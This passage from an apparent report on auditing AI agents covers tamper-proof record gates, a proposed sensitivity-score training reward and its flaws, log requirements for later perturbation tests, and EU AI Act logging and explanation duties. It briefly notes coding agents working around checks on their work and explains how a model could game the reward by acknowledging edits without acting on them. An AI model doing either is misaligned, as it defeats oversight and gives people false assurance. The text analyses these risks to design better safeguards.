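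The signature would show that nobody had changed the record since signing but, as Kainan and Hershman acknowledge, not that the record was complete or its claims true. Their gate could also apply fixed rules to individual fields, for example that a named person had reviewed the change. A fixed rule can't determine whether the code matches a requirement written in ordinary prose, so they would leave that to a separate system that reads the logs. One of the queries they propose checks whether the agents had seen the necessary context. By itself, that is another check that a perfunctory read would pass.

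Agents may also work around gates, as some coding agents did with checks on their work. A gate is therefore safer if it reads values directly from the source and the agent has no permission to edit the records or the gate.

### Training on sensitivity scores

Changing the model itself would help where no gate can compute the right action. Higher reasoning effort made one model follow up planted solutions more often, but training models to respond to surprises did not. Turk suggests using the Causal Sensitivity Score from the oncology study as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher scores more likely. A model would receive pairs of original and edited charts and get a higher reward when its recommendations changed in the expected direction. Turk proposes this for future work and has not trained a model with it.

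The score in its present form would be a poor training reward. It gives half credit for acknowledging a new fact, so a model that mentioned every edit and never changed a treatment would score 0.5, more than any of the six models in the study. Mentioning a fact is easier than working out what follows from it, so training might quickly produce this behavior, making the model's explanations look better without changing its plans.

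The score also penalizes a model that rightly keeps its plan when an edit makes no medical sense. Turk intends to filter out such edits and to give half credit to a model that identifies the case as incoherent. Under that rule, a model that accepted an impossible operation and changed the treatment would still score twice as high as one that identified the problem.

Even with coherent edits, a reward based only on changes that should matter doesn't penalize the model for reacting to changes that shouldn't. The model sees one chart at a time, so it can't learn to detect the edit itself, but it could learn to change its plan in response to any striking entry, including an outdated record or another patient's result. An agent that used to neglect evidence would then accept it too readily, like the financial advisers that repeated false risk scores.

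A safer reward would subtract how often the agent's response changes after irrelevant or unreliable edits, as the difference *D* does, and also require responses to relevant edits to change in the right direction. An agent that reacted to every edit would then gain nothing by it. Developers would need several runs for each version of each case, which makes training more expensive. They would also have to test the model on kinds of edits not used in training, because it might learn patterns specific to the program that writes the edits.

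### Records that make a later test possible

An operator can still use a perturbation test months later to check whether an agent used a particular result, if the log preserves enough of the original run. Mahale sets out twelve requirements for such logs, based on the inputs his methods need to trace a decision to its causes. The table gives the ones that matter most for rerunning an agent.

| What to record | Why a later test needs it | Cost |
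|---|---|---|
| The order of steps, and which earlier result each one used | To rebuild what the agent had seen | Low |
| The full input and output of every step | To replace one result and keep the rest | Grows with use |
| The versions of the model and the software running it | To separate the agent's behaviour from changes in the system | Low |
| The outside data each tool read, and when | To keep the rest of the world the same | Grows with use |
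| Which tools are unsafe to run again | To block them during the test | Low |
| How the software generated each random choice | To repeat later steps exactly | Free if planned, impossible to add later |
| The model's probabilities at each choice | To match the original and altered runs more closely | Highest |

A test that compares averages over many runs, like the one with forty builds, does not need the last two rows. It does need access to the same version of the model, and no log can preserve that access if the provider withdraws the version. Mahale has not tried the specification on a live system, and he based his cost estimates on reasoning rather than measurement.

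The EU's AI Act also requires logs but specifies little about their contents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the amending regulation on EUR-Lex postpones it to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes assessing creditworthiness. The same date applies to Article 11, on technical documentation, and Article 13, on transparency. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028.

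Mahale points out that Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. The provider of a credit-scoring agent decides how much detail is appropriate for its logs. A bank could record that its agent queried an applicant's payment history without keeping what the query returned, and nobody could then run the test. A European logging standard now in preparation may be more specific. Providers and deployers must keep logs for at least six months, but technical documentation must remain available for ten years, so the logs of a disputed decision may be deleted long before the description of the system that made it.

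Many existing systems may be exempt from these duties. Under the amended Article 111 on EUR-Lex, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Article 86 applies earlier, from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 (quoted from the consolidated Act in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*), because the amendment did not postpone it. It entitles people to an explanation when a decision based on the output of an Annex III system significantly affects them. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). Mahale therefore treats the right as already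 in force. How widely it applies in practice before December 2027 is less certain, because the amendment also postponed most of Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk.

Mahale reads Article 86 as not requiring an explanation of how the system arrived at its output. So a bank could meet the requirement by telling a rejected applicant that its agent had reviewed their payment history and recommended a refusal, without knowing whether the history had affected the recommendation.
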